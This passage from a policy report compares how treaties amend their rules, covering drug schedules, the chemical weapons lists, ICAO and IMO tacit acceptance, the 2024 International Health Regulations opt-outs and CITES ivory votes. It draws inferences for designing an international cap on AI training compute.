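The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances covers drugs such as LSD and many synthetic cannabinoids. The same Commission votes on its schedules, but a change needs 36 votes, two thirds of all members. The 2020 cannabis proposal would have fallen nine votes short under this rule.

A change under the 1971 convention takes full effect after 180 days. Within that time, a party can give notice that exceptional circumstances prevent it from fully applying the controls on a substance that the Commission has added to a schedule or moved to a stricter one. The party must give reasons and still apply the minimum controls set by the convention. For a substance new to the schedules, these include licences and prescriptions. If the Commission moves a substance from Schedule IV to the stricter Schedule II, the party must at least keep applying the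 Schedule IV controls.

The right applies only when the Commission tightens controls. A state cannot give notice against a decision to move a substance to a looser schedule or delete it. Like the proviso in the plant protection convention, the right protects only states that want more freedom than the majority allows.

A state can also abstain from a vote without disputing the result. Marijuana Moment reports that the United States abstained when the Commission voted to control HHC, a cannabis-like compound, and then said its existing controls would already meet the new obligations.

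### Changing the chemical weapons lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists toxic chemicals and their ingredients in three schedules, with the strictest limits and inspections for Schedule 1. Article XV has an amendment procedure for the main text and a lighter one for "changes" to the annexes. The lighter procedure has nearly the same steps and time limits as the one in the later test-ban treaty, and it is also meant for administrative or technical changes. But the convention explicitly requires all changes to the schedules to use it. A training cap would need the same kind of explicit wording.

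States first used the procedure to change the schedules after attackers poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a Novichok nerve agent that was on none of the schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such agents to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018. The dates below come from *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), a decision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty.

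The Director-General had 60 days to evaluate the proposal and did so by 14 December. The Executive Council then had 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection, and on 14 January 2019 it recommended adoption. The parties would have approved the change by default if none had objected within another 90 days. CBW Events (2019), a chemical and biological weapons monitoring project, reports that Russia objected on 9 April.

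A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, where every party has a vote. The Conference treats the proposal as a matter of substance, so it seeks consensus first and, if that fails, can decide by two thirds of the parties present and voting. If the Conference adopts the change, it enters into force for every party 180 days after the official notice. An objector can therefore force a debate and delay the change but can't exempt itself, whereas under the health regulations a state that rejects a change isn't bound by it.

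Russia had meanwhile proposed its own additions, and Burundi objected to the outcome of the Council's discussion of them. Russia then held talks with the three sponsors of the first proposal and submitted a modified text in September, according to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). The changes took effect on 7 June 2020. Without an objection, the first proposal could have taken effect by about October 2019, so Russia's objection delayed it by roughly eight months.

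Russia also gained from the delay. It dropped its opposition after the other states had accepted its alternative proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. This suggests that if parties to a training treaty wanted to raise its cap, a cautious state could use the same right to object as a way to bargain for more inspections, even if its objection could not block the change.

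Both 2019 changes tightened the rules and passed by consensus, so the procedure has not yet bound an unwilling state. Removing a chemical from the lists would follow the same steps. It would loosen declaration and inspection requirements, but the chemical would still be illegal as a weapon, because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for that purpose, listed or not. As with cannabis, the easier procedure changes the level of control but not the central ban, whereas a vote to raise a training cap would change the central obligation.

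### Compliance after a narrow vote to loosen

The 25 states that lost the cannabis vote did not have to change anything. Like the Montreal Protocol, the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961) lets a party apply stricter controls than the treaty requires, so a government that voted no could keep its existing law. The lack of open defiance afterwards is therefore weak evidence of how states respond to being outvoted.

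The outvoted states lost the right to hold other states to the stricter rule. Hungary's main fear was that the decision would signal to the public that cannabis was safer than people had thought. The practical stakes were low, since Schedule I still limits production and trade everywhere. They would be much higher in a training treaty, because a state outvoted on a higher cap would have to match its rivals' larger training runs, accept a disadvantage, or leave the treaty.

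A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A change to the annexes takes effect only after 180 days, so an outvoted party could leave before the change bound it. If a training treaty had similar periods, a vote of 27 to 25 to raise the cap could prompt some members to leave that would have stayed under a broader agreement.

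A one-vote majority is also easy to lose. Hungary's change of position shows how an election in one country can shift the balance, although in the drug system a reversal would also need a new WHO recommendation. Without such a check, a training cap that moved by simple majority could rise at one meeting and fall at the next, and developers would have a reason to start their largest runs while the higher cap lasted. Requiring two thirds, as the 1971 convention and the chemical weapons Conference do, would make such swings less likely, but it would also make it harder to restore a lower cap if raising it proved to be a mistake. (These points about a training treaty are inferences.)

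## Tacit acceptance: aviation and shipping standards

Aviation and shipping treaties set a waiting period after the vote on a change, and a government that does nothing in that time accepts the change. This is called *tacit acceptance*. Because governments don't have to ratify the change, it usually takes effect within two years and sometimes within months.

A treaty can give governments two different powers during the waiting period. With a *collective block*, a change fails for every party if enough of them object. With an *individual opt-out*, one party can stay outside a change that still applies to the others. Suppose a training treaty has 60 parties and a third of them can block a change. If 20 object to raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, the cap stays at 10^24 for everyone. If only 19 object, the cap rises, but each of the 19 can opt out and remain bound by the 10^24 cap.

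Changes to aviation and shipping standards mostly add or tighten requirements. They are good evidence of how fast tacit acceptance works and how rarely governments object, but they provide little evidence of how governments would treat a relaxation.

### How ICAO adopts a standard

According to Marciniak's *Procedura milczącej zgody (tacit acceptance)* (2022), the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), is generally regarded as the first multilateral treaty with this procedure. The convention has 193 parties. Four articles of the official text, ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), set out the steps.

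1. Article 37 has ICAO adopt and amend international standards on subjects such as airworthiness, pilots' licences and air traffic control. Article 54(l) gives this task to ICAO's Council, which places the standards in annexes.
2. Under Article 90, two thirds of the Council must vote for a new annex or an amendment. The Council has 36 elected members, so that means 24 votes.
3. The Council sends the text to all parties. It takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of the parties register their disapproval.
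4. Under Article 38, a party that finds a standard impracticable, or "deems it necessary" to have a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference. After an amendment it has 60 days from adoption to do so. The Council then informs the other parties.

Twenty-four governments can thus set a standard for 193 unless 97 disapprove. No majority is known to have disapproved a standard since the convention entered into force in 1947. This doesn't prove that governments liked every standard, because assembling 97 written disapprovals in three months would be hard, and a government that objects can act alone by notifying a difference. ICAO also consults governments on drafts before the Council votes, which probably removes many proposals that would have met wide opposition.

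A party can differ from a standard indefinitely without anyone's approval. Its main duty is to report the difference, which governments do unevenly. ICAO's Assembly, where all parties sit, has repeatedly urged them to notify their differences. A state that has filed no notice may comply fully, or it may never have compared its own rules with the standard, so the notices on file understate how far national practice departs from the annexes.

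Under Article 12, states cannot opt out of the convention's rules over the high seas, since aircraft following different national rules in the same airspace could collide. The drafters allowed opt-outs where a state's choice mainly affected its own territory and withheld them where everyone depended on a common rule. One inference is that a training limit should not allow opt-outs either, because it depends on mutual restraint.

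### Why shipping gave up explicit acceptance

By contrast, amendments to the early treaties of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two thirds, had formally accepted them. IMO's *Conventions* explains that an amendment normally needed more acceptances than the original treaty had needed to enter into force, especially once a treaty had many parties.

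Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to become law. In 1974 they wrote a new convention that incorporated all six sets. The amendments probably failed more from inertia than from opposition, since governments had adopted them in the first place.

The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical annexes, as did MARPOL, the 1973 treaty on pollution from ships. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence than the correlations in Bélanger and Morin's survey, because the organisation and the subject stayed the same while the procedure changed.

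| Treaty | Who adopts a change | Waiting period | Objections that block it for everyone | What one party can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention | Two thirds of ICAO's Council | About three months | A majority of the parties | Notify a difference |
| SOLAS (most annexes) | Two thirds of the parties present and voting | Two years by default and at least one, then six months | More than one third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage | Object and stay outside the change |
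| MARPOL (annexes) | Two thirds of the parties present and voting | At least ten months, then six more | At least one third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage | Declare that it does not accept the change, or that the change needs its express approval |

The IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee adopted a recent set of MARPOL amendments at its session of 27 April to 1 May 2026. They will count as accepted on 1 March 2027 unless enough parties object first, and will enter into force on 1 September 2027, according to IMO's *Report Of The Marine Environment Protection Committee On Its Eighty Fourth Session*. Russia reserved its position on a new zone of stricter emission limits in the North-East Atlantic, and the United States reserved its position on giving parties access to data on ships' fuel use. The reservations leave both states free to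 object later, but two states are fewer than the one third of parties whose objections would block the amendments.

The choice between tacit and explicit acceptance matters most when many governments are indifferent. Suppose that a treaty has 120 parties, of which 60 favour a change, 30 oppose it and 30 do nothing. Under MARPOL's tacit rule, it would take 40 objections to block the change, so it enters into force, provided that the 30 objectors have less than half of the shipping tonnage. Under explicit acceptance, the same change needs 80 acceptances and fails with 60, because the 30 silent parties no longer count as accepting it.

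The tonnage test gives extra weight to states with large ship registries, such as Liberia and Panama, where foreign owners register much of the world's fleet. If a training treaty weighted states by computing power in the same way, the states with the most weight would be the least likely to block a higher cap, so drafters who want the blocking rule to restrain relaxations would do better to count each state equally (an inference).

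### The fight over the Net-Zero Framework

Under MARPOL, the committee can choose to require explicit acceptance of an annex amendment when it adopts the text. This option attracted little attention until October 2025, when it became part of a dispute over whether ships should pay for their greenhouse gas emissions.

The proposed Net-Zero Framework would set a falling limit on the emissions from each unit of energy a ship uses. Ships above the limit would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund for cleaner fuels and for developing countries. In April 2025, 63 member states voted to approve a draft of the framework, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Adoption still required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting at an extraordinary session on 14–17 October.

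The drafters had assumed tacit acceptance, with the framework entering into force late in 2027 and ships monitoring their emissions under it from 1 January 2028. At the October session, a proposal backed by the United States called for explicit acceptance. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, reports that many delegations supported the proposal while others insisted on the usual procedure. The group preparing the final text included both options, according to *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. Under the explicit option, the framework would have needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties to MARPOL's air pollution annex, together representing half of the world's tonnage.

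One serious argument for changing the procedure was that a government's silence is too weak a form of consent to a new system of payments. Tacit acceptance developed as a way to make technical corrections, while the framework would create a fund and collect very large sums for it. Several states doubted that MARPOL could be used for that at all, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that it could if the parties so decided.

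Opponents of explicit acceptance argued that it might have kept the framework from taking effect without anyone having to vote it down. BIMCO expected entry into force to come much later, "if it happened at all". It also noted that the text contained fixed dates, so some duties might have started on paper before the rules became law. Both sides had a point, but the history of SOLAS suggests that the opponents were right to worry that the framework might never enter into force.

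The committee never voted on the procedure. Singapore proposed a delay and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on it, according to Offshore Energy (2025). Members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn the session for a year, as recorded in DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025). If all 106 had voted on adoption and only those 49 had supported it, the framework would have fallen 22 votes short of the 71 it needed.

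That comparison is rough because IMO members outside MARPOL could vote on the adjournment but not on adoption, and some of those who wanted a delay did not oppose the framework. China voted to postpone, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*, but was among the framework's supporters a year later. Still, the adjournment shows that a simple majority can use a procedural motion to stop a change before it comes to a vote.

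### The return of the framework in 2026

Sea and Job (2026) reported that before the spring session of 2026, the United States asked the IMO to "end consideration" of the framework and not to resume the adjourned meeting. The committee instead planned to resume the meeting on 4 December, if the regular session that week agreed. It also adopted the uncontroversial amendments that had been stuck in the same package, which were due to enter into force in September 2027. Tacit acceptance therefore continued to work for routine changes while the framework stalled.

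Some governments still wanted to adopt the framework without reopening it. Others objected to its cost or its reliance on scarce fuels, and some thought a fund needed a separate treaty, according to LISCR's *IMO MEPC 84 Meeting Summary* (2026). A working group in late November ended without an agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations in the group argued that mandatory payments fell outside MARPOL's air pollution annex.

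On 30 November the IMO extended the regular session to cover 4 December, the day reserved for the adjourned extraordinary session. This ruled out a vote on adoption, because the IMO had circulated the amendments for adoption only at the extraordinary session. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's Secretary-General, argued against a vote on political grounds, saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, certification and enforcement (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

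The session produced a three-page outline rather than a legal text. Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030. The outline replaces the framework's two tiers of targets with a single curve that splits into two at an unspecified later date. It would also let companies invest in emission-cutting projects instead of paying into the fund, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Governments will negotiate a new text in April 2027, and the extraordinary session could resume that October.

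Most countries still backed the framework's core design, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). But The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that a senior US shipping official threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the plan. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the delay came from the voting rules and how much from the power of the states that opposed the plan.

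The weaker outline isn't a relaxation in the legal sense, because the framework never bound anyone. The October session is more useful for designing a training treaty. If the parties can choose the acceptance procedure when they adopt a change, opponents have a second way to stop it. If a majority voted for a cap of 10^25 FLOP, cautious states could demand explicit acceptance and then block the cap by not ratifying it. Opponents of a tighter cap could use the same tactic. Drafters could prevent both by fixing the procedure in the treaty and counting every deadline from entry into force instead of naming calendar dates. These points are inferences from the shipping case.

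### Why opponents did not simply opt out

MARPOL would have allowed the United States or Saudi Arabia to declare that it did not accept the framework. Both instead tried to stop it for everyone. One likely reason is that shipping depends on access to other countries' ports.

A party that declines an amendment to a MARPOL annex counts as a non-party for the purposes of that amendment, and ports must treat the ships of non-parties no more favourably than other ships. A shipowner who registered in a country that had opted out would therefore still have to meet the rule wherever the ship called. Similarly, if inspectors find that a ship's condition clearly doesn't match its safety certificate, SOLAS requires the port state to keep it from sailing until it can do so safely.

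In aviation, a government can opt out of a standard, but its airlines may lose routes as a result. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, states must recognise each other's aircraft and crew certificates only if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. Under Articles 39 and 40, an aircraft whose certificate records a shortfall from those standards may not fly internationally without the permission of each state it enters.

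These checks discourage states from opting out of a tighter standard. If ICAO instead lowered a minimum standard, a state that preferred the old one could keep it for its own aircraft, but Article 33 would require it to recognise foreign certificates that met the new minimum. Stricter states have more freedom in shipping because a country can generally set its own conditions for entering its ports. The EU already regulates the fuel that ships use on voyages to and from its ports. The shipping industry wants IMO rules to replace regional charges so that nobody pays twice for the same emissions.

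### Whether AI training has a port

AI training currently has no equivalent check, but a state could create part of one by refusing to let companies sell models trained above the cap. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes a small way in this direction. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the company that places it on the EU market. The Act sets conditions for selling these models rather than banning them, but it shows that a market rule can refer to training computation.

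Such a rule would be weaker than a port inspection for two reasons, both of them inferences. An inspector can board a ship and test its fuel, but nobody can reliably tell from a finished model how much computation went into training it, so the importing state would need records from the developer or monitoring at the data centre. People can also copy a model or use it over a network from abroad, so there is no single point of entry to guard.

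The larger difference is that a cargo ship barred from ports is worth little to its owner, while a model shut out of foreign markets could still serve its home market, its country's armed forces or the developer's own research. If the treaty is meant to prevent dangerous models from existing, it has already failed by the time a sales ban takes effect.

The supply of chips is a closer parallel to a port, because it can be controlled before training begins. The largest training runs need many specialised chips from a few manufacturers, and supplier states could withhold them from anyone who exceeded the cap. That would put pressure on a state that opted out of a tighter limit, as long as the suppliers supported the limit. It would be much less help to a state that wanted to keep 10^24 after the others had moved to 10^25, unless that state was a supplier. A state keeping the lower limit would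 have more use for the power to refuse foreign models, and should check that the treaty had no clause like Article 33 removing that power.

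## Rejection by individual states: the 2024 International Health Regulations amendments

The International Health Regulations are the World Health Organization's binding rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks and on the health measures that countries may apply to travellers, ships and aircraft. They have 197 parties. Here too, a party that does not reject an amendment is taken to accept it, but parties cannot block it collectively as they can in shipping. The amendment enters into force for the rest no matter how many reject it. In 2024 WHO's members adopted the largest set of changes since the current version was agreed in 2005, and eleven parties rejected it.

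The amendments mainly tightened the Regulations. Each party must now name a national authority to coordinate its work under them and maintain a longer, more specific list of capacities, such as laboratories and surveillance. The case is good evidence of how states use an opt-out to avoid new duties, but not of how they would use one when a limit is loosened.

### How silence becomes consent

Article 21 of WHO's Constitution allows the World Health Assembly, where all members sit, to adopt regulations on a short list of subjects, including quarantine. Under Article 22 these bind every member after due notice, except those that notify the Director-General of a rejection or reservation in time. Article 59 of the Regulations sets the timetable for an amendment:

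1. The Director-General notifies the parties that the Assembly has adopted it. The deadlines run from this notice and not from the Assembly's decision.
2. Each party has 10 months to reject the amendment or make a reservation. A later notice has no effect.
3. The amendment enters into force 12 months after the notice for every party that has not rejected it.
4. A party that can't change its domestic rules in time may declare this within the 10 months. The amendment still binds it, but it gets up to 12 more months to make the changes.

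A *rejection* under Article 61 keeps the whole amendment from applying to the state that makes it. The state doesn't have to give reasons or get anyone else's agreement. It can withdraw the rejection at any time, and the amendment then normally binds it as soon as the Director-General receives the notice. But a state that missed the deadline can't reject the amendment later.

A state that makes a *reservation* under Article 62 accepts the amendment except for a stated part. The reservation must be compatible with the Regulations' object and purpose. The other parties have three months to object, and the reservation stands unless a third of them, now 66 states, do so. If they do and the reserving state doesn't withdraw the reservation, the Assembly can refuse it by majority vote. The amendment then stays out of force for that state until it withdraws the reservation.

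A state that wants to refuse only one clause therefore faces more scrutiny than a state that refuses everything. It can't avoid this by calling its notice a partial rejection, because Article 62 treats that as a reservation. However, if the reservation fails, the state is in the same position as if it had refused everything, so it loses at most the part it was willing to accept.

### Who rejected the amendments, and why

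The Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. The Director-General sent the notice 110 days later, on 19 September. That set a rejection deadline of 19 July 2025 and an entry-into-force date of 19 September 2025.

| Response | States | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection because domestic approval was unfinished | Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Germany, Netherlands, Philippines | Not bound until they withdraw the rejection |
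| Rejection on other grounds, or with no grounds given | Argentina, Israel, Italy, United States | Not bound until they withdraw the rejection |
| Reservation | Holy See, Switzerland | Bound, except for the reserved parts |
| Declaration that domestic changes would take longer | Croatia, Cyprus, France, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta, South Africa | Bound, with up to 12 more months to adjust |

By November 2025 only 28 parties had sent WHO a formal notice about the amendments, and several of those notices simply welcomed the changes. About 165 parties became bound without sending anything.

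Most of the rejections came from governments that supported the changes. Canada praised the amendments in its rejection letter, and Austria called its rejection preliminary. Germany expressed great regret in its note. The Bundesministerium für Gesundheit's draft of the law approving the amendments, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu den Änderungen vom 1. Juni 2024* (2025), is dated 7 July 2025, twelve days before the deadline. Parliament's lower house passed the law on 6 November and the upper house approved it on 19 December, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zu den Änderungen vom 1. Juni 2024 der Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften (2005)* (2025). Germany then withdrew its rejection, and Canada has since done the same.

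France also needed to change its laws, but it used the declaration instead. The amendments have bound it since September 2025, and it had until September 2026 to make its own rules comply. The declaration does not help a government whose constitution forbids it to accept a new obligation before parliament approves it.

Italy's health minister rejected all the amendments in a short letter that gave no reason. WHO received it on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. In May the Council of the EU had invited member states to accept the amendments in the EU's interest. Five EU members rejected them anyway, and Italy was the only one of the five that did not cite unfinished domestic procedures. *Introductory note to Int’l Health Regulations (2005)* (Burci, 2026) groups Italy with Argentina, Israel and the United States as states that seem to have acted for political reasons, mostly concerns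 about sovereignty. The letters from Italy, Argentina and Israel provide little evidence of motive. Argentina referred to legal, institutional and budgetary implications, and Israel to "the continuation of the current circumstances".

### The United States and WHO's reply

The United States gave its reasons in a joint statement by its health department, HHS, and the State Department on 18 July 2025. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected that the amendments:

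- expanded WHO's authority in health emergencies, including its role in pandemic declarations and in promoting "equitable access" to medical products
- would give WHO undue influence over the US response to an outbreak
- did too little about WHO's exposure to political influence and censorship, above all from China
- used vague terms and had been written without enough public input
- could restrict the flow of public health information, and would compel countries to adopt digital health documents

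WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the statement contained inaccuracies. He accepted that states have the right to decide whether to adopt amendments (Cullinan, 2025, *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats is Based on ‘Inaccuracies’*). But he said that member states had proposed and negotiated these amendments, and that WHO has never had the power to order lockdowns or travel restrictions. The United States took an active part in the talks and, under the Biden administration, was a vice-chair of the group that negotiated the text.

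The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert, and must assess whether medical products are available during a crisis. Both changes enlarge WHO's role, as the US statement claimed, but WHO is right on the main point because neither lets it give orders to a government. The claim about digital documents is wrong, since the amended rules allow health documents in digital or non-digital form.

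The concern about information has more basis, because the amendments add "addressing misinformation and disinformation" to the capacities that parties must develop. Switzerland had a similar concern and, citing freedom of expression, made a reservation on that point but accepted the rest. The United States could have done the same if that had been its only objection.

The United States joined the consensus in June 2024 under one administration and rejected the amendments in July 2025 under another. An election can fall within the ten-month window for opting out, and a government that joins a consensus does not bind its successor until the window closes. This suggests that if a training treaty used the same procedure and its parties voted to raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, they would not know which of them the new cap covered until the last day for opting out.

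### Why a state leaving WHO still had to reject

In January 2025 the United States had announced that it was leaving WHO, which requires a year's notice. It was therefore still a member on 19 July 2025, and the amendments would have bound it from 19 September if it had said nothing. In the joint statement, the United States acknowledged that the amendments were due to become binding "regardless of our withdrawal from the WHO".

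Leaving WHO might not have ended the obligation either, because a state can be a party to the Regulations without being a WHO member, as the Holy See is. Article 64 lets a non-member that has become a party withdraw on six months' notice, but it is unclear from the wording whether this covers a state that joined the Regulations as a member and later left WHO. *Update from the World Health Organization*, a presentation by WHO officials Shideed and Barragán Montes, still lists the United States as a party, bound by the text without the 2024 amendments.

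Again by inference, drafters should specify what happens to pending changes when a party gives notice to leave. Otherwise a state could become bound by a new rule during its last months in a treaty, or have to file two separate notices to avoid it.

### How the 2022 amendments put parties on different clocks

The ten-month deadline was new. In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad revision of the Regulations, but that May the Assembly could agree only on changes to the final clauses, which made future amendments take effect sooner. According to a summary by Germany's lower house, the Bundestag, the changes cut the time to entry into force from 24 months to 12, the time to reject an amendment or enter a reservation from 18 months to 10, and the time to object to another state's reservation from six months to three.

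Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected these 2022 amendments. Iran gave no reason. The Netherlands had not finished its domestic approval, and New Zealand wanted more time to consider. Slovakia's new government objected to the shorter deadlines themselves, because it feared that the larger revision then under negotiation would conflict with its constitution.

The changes entered into force for everyone else on 31 May 2024, one day before the Assembly adopted the larger package. That package therefore reached the parties on two timetables:

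| | Parties that accepted the 2022 amendments | Iran, Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to reject or reserve | 19 July 2025 | 19 March 2026 |
| Entry into force if not rejected | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2026 |
| Deadline to object to the Swiss and Holy See reservations | 8 November 2025 | 8 February 2026 |

The Netherlands had a later deadline, in March 2026, but it rejected the 2024 amendments in February 2025 because it already expected its parliament to need more time than that deadline allowed.

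Three versions of the Regulations were then in force. Shideed and Barragán Montes, writing after Germany's withdrawal but before Canada's, counted 184 parties bound by the fully amended text, nine by the text as amended in 2014 and 2022, and four by the text as amended only in 2014.

The shorter deadline probably caused some of the rejections. Germany's parliament finished its work on the amendments in December 2025. The old rules would have given Germany until March 2026, so it would have had no need to reject. Burci suggests that, in hindsight, the rejections cast doubt on whether shortening the period was wise. But the amendments also entered into force for 182 parties in September 2025, a year earlier than the old rules would have allowed. That extra year seems worth a handful of temporary rejections, because the package is meant to prepare for the next pandemic.

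The same split would be more awkward in a training treaty. Suppose that the parties first shortened the waiting period from 24 months to 12, a few of them opted out, and all of them later agreed to raise the cap to 10^25. Most parties could begin larger runs a year before the rest, although nobody had opposed the higher cap. Drafters could avoid this by allowing opt-outs only from changes of substance and requiring changes to the procedure itself to bind everyone or no one. (This is an inference from the health case.)

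### What the opt-outs cost and what they saved

One drawback of individual rejection is legal confusion. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, the states that rejected the amendments will not have accepted that level of alert. The older alert, a "public health emergency of international concern", exists in all three versions of the Regulations. WHO used it for an Ebola outbreak in 2026, so the rejections did not affect which countries the declaration covered.

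It is also unclear which states can join the new implementation committee. The amended text opens it to "all States Parties", which presumably means only those that have accepted the article creating it. The committee was due to hold its first meeting from 31 August to 2 September 2026. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), in *WHO*, a report for the campaign group Third World Network, criticised a draft plan to fill its technical subcommittee from existing lists of experts. They noted that one of these lists may include experts from states that are not parties to the 2024 amendments. Nationals of a state that rejected the amendments could then advise on how to carry them out.

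The rejections also kept some rich countries, including the United States and Italy, out of the new mechanism for coordinating money for poorer countries' health systems. The loss of funding was probably small, because the amendments did not set up the new fund that developing countries had asked for or require anyone to pay into one.

Despite these drawbacks, the opt-out let about 180 states move ahead without waiting for the others. If the amendments had needed ratification, the roughly 165 states that said nothing would each have had to act, and the seven governments with unfinished procedures would have been no further ahead. WHO's separate Pandemic Agreement of 2025 does need ratification before it can enter into force (South Centre, 2025). The opt-out also kept the states that rejected the amendments bound by the older Regulations, including the duties to report outbreaks.

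How long the gaps last depends on the reason for them. A rejection made because a parliament has not yet acted ends when it does, as in Germany. Political opposition has lasted longer. In October 2026 the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed a United Nations declaration on pandemics that 153 countries supported, according to Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026).

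States do not routinely reject amendments to the Regulations. A 2014 amendment made yellow fever vaccination certificates valid for life, so countries could no longer demand a booster from travellers. This narrow tightening of the rules was based on settled science, and it took effect for every party in July 2016.

Partial coverage is tolerable in public health because most of the duties are useful even when some states stay out. A country that detects an outbreak early protects itself and its neighbours, so it has reason to keep its laboratories open even if Italy rejects the amendments.

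## Votes to relax a trade ban: CITES and the ivory sales

Parties to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, can also opt out of a change they dislike. But unlike the parties to the health regulations, they regularly vote on whether to loosen a rule. They banned the international ivory trade in 1989, allowed two limited sales, in 1999 and 2008, and have agreed to none since. The evidence from CITES is therefore mostly about decisions to relax rules, but it concerns trade, which takes a buyer and a seller, rather than something a state can do alone.

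### How the appendices change

The *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (CITES, 1973) places species in three appendices. Appendix I lists species threatened with extinction, and parties may not allow commercial trade in them. Appendix II species may be traded with an export permit, which the exporting state should issue only if the trade will not harm the species' survival. A country can put its own species in Appendix III without a vote, to get other countries' help in controlling exports.

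Article XV of CITES sets out how the conference of the parties changes the first two appendices:

1. A party sends its proposal to the Secretariat at least 150 days before the conference.
2. The Secretariat consults the other parties and passes on the responses at least 30 days before the conference.
3. The proposal needs two thirds of the parties present and voting. Abstentions do not count.
4. The change enters into force 90 days after the conference for every party, except those that enter a reservation within the 90 days.

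Relaxing a control takes the same majority as tightening one, so the voting rule favours whatever is already in place. At the conference in Samarkand in late 2025, 49 parties voted to end controls on giraffes from eight southern African countries, 48 voted against and 38 abstained, as Harris, Botchwey and colleagues reported in *CITES CoP20 Highlights* (2025). The proposal failed because it needed 65 votes, two-thirds of the 97 cast for or against. A proposal to give the striped hyena the strictest protection also failed there, with 75 votes in favour and 47 against, when it needed 82.

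If several proposals concern the same species, the conference votes first on the one that would restrict trade least, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025). If a training treaty used the same rule, its parties would vote on a cap of 10^26 FLOP before one of 10^25, so states that wanted the smaller increase would first have to defeat the larger one (an inference).

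### Why moving a species down is harder

The same voting rule applies to tightening and relaxing trade limits, but the criteria for proposals differ. Under the conference's Resolution Conf. 9.24, parties should act in the best interest of a species when its status or the effect of trade is uncertain. A species normally has to move from Appendix I to Appendix II, where parties monitor the trade over at least two intervals between conferences, before they can remove the species from the appendices altogether.

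A species can move down to Appendix II only if it no longer meets the biological criteria for Appendix I and a safeguard applies. For example, the species may be in little demand, the conference may be satisfied with its management and with enforcement, or the proposal may include an export quota.

A past decline can also meet one of the criteria for Appendix I, a marked decline in the wild, if it could resume, according to CITES's *Consideration of Proposals for Amendment of Appendices I and II* (2019). The guideline for a recent decline is a fall of at least 50 percent over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. CITES documents take an elephant generation as 25 years, so the period for elephants is 75 years. A population that fell from 100,000 to 30,000 in that time and then recovered to 45,000 would still meet the guideline.

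The criteria guide the vote but do not decide it. In 2025 Canada proposed moving the peregrine falcon down to Appendix II. Britain and China agreed that the bird no longer met the biological criteria, but opponents said that the global data were insufficient, and the proposal failed by 61 votes to 74. Delegates also cited insufficient evidence when opposing stricter protection for the hyena, so doubt has worked against both relaxing and tightening controls.

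### The first sale and the terms of the second

Parties put African elephants in Appendix II in 1976, but efforts to run a controlled, licensed trade failed, according to *Field note from CITES CoP 17 on elephants and the ivory trade* (2017). In 1989 they moved the species to Appendix I. They returned the populations of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II in 1997 and South Africa's in 2000, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment in *Conservation and Sustainable Use of Wildlife*. Notes attached to these listings, called annotations, limited what the four countries could sell.

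In 1999 Japan paid $5 million for almost 50 tonnes of ivory from the first three countries, according to TRAFFIC's *China approved for controlled ivory imports from Africa*. Nobody had collected comparable data on poaching beforehand, so the effect of the sale is unknown. CITES then set up a monitoring programme in case there were further sales.

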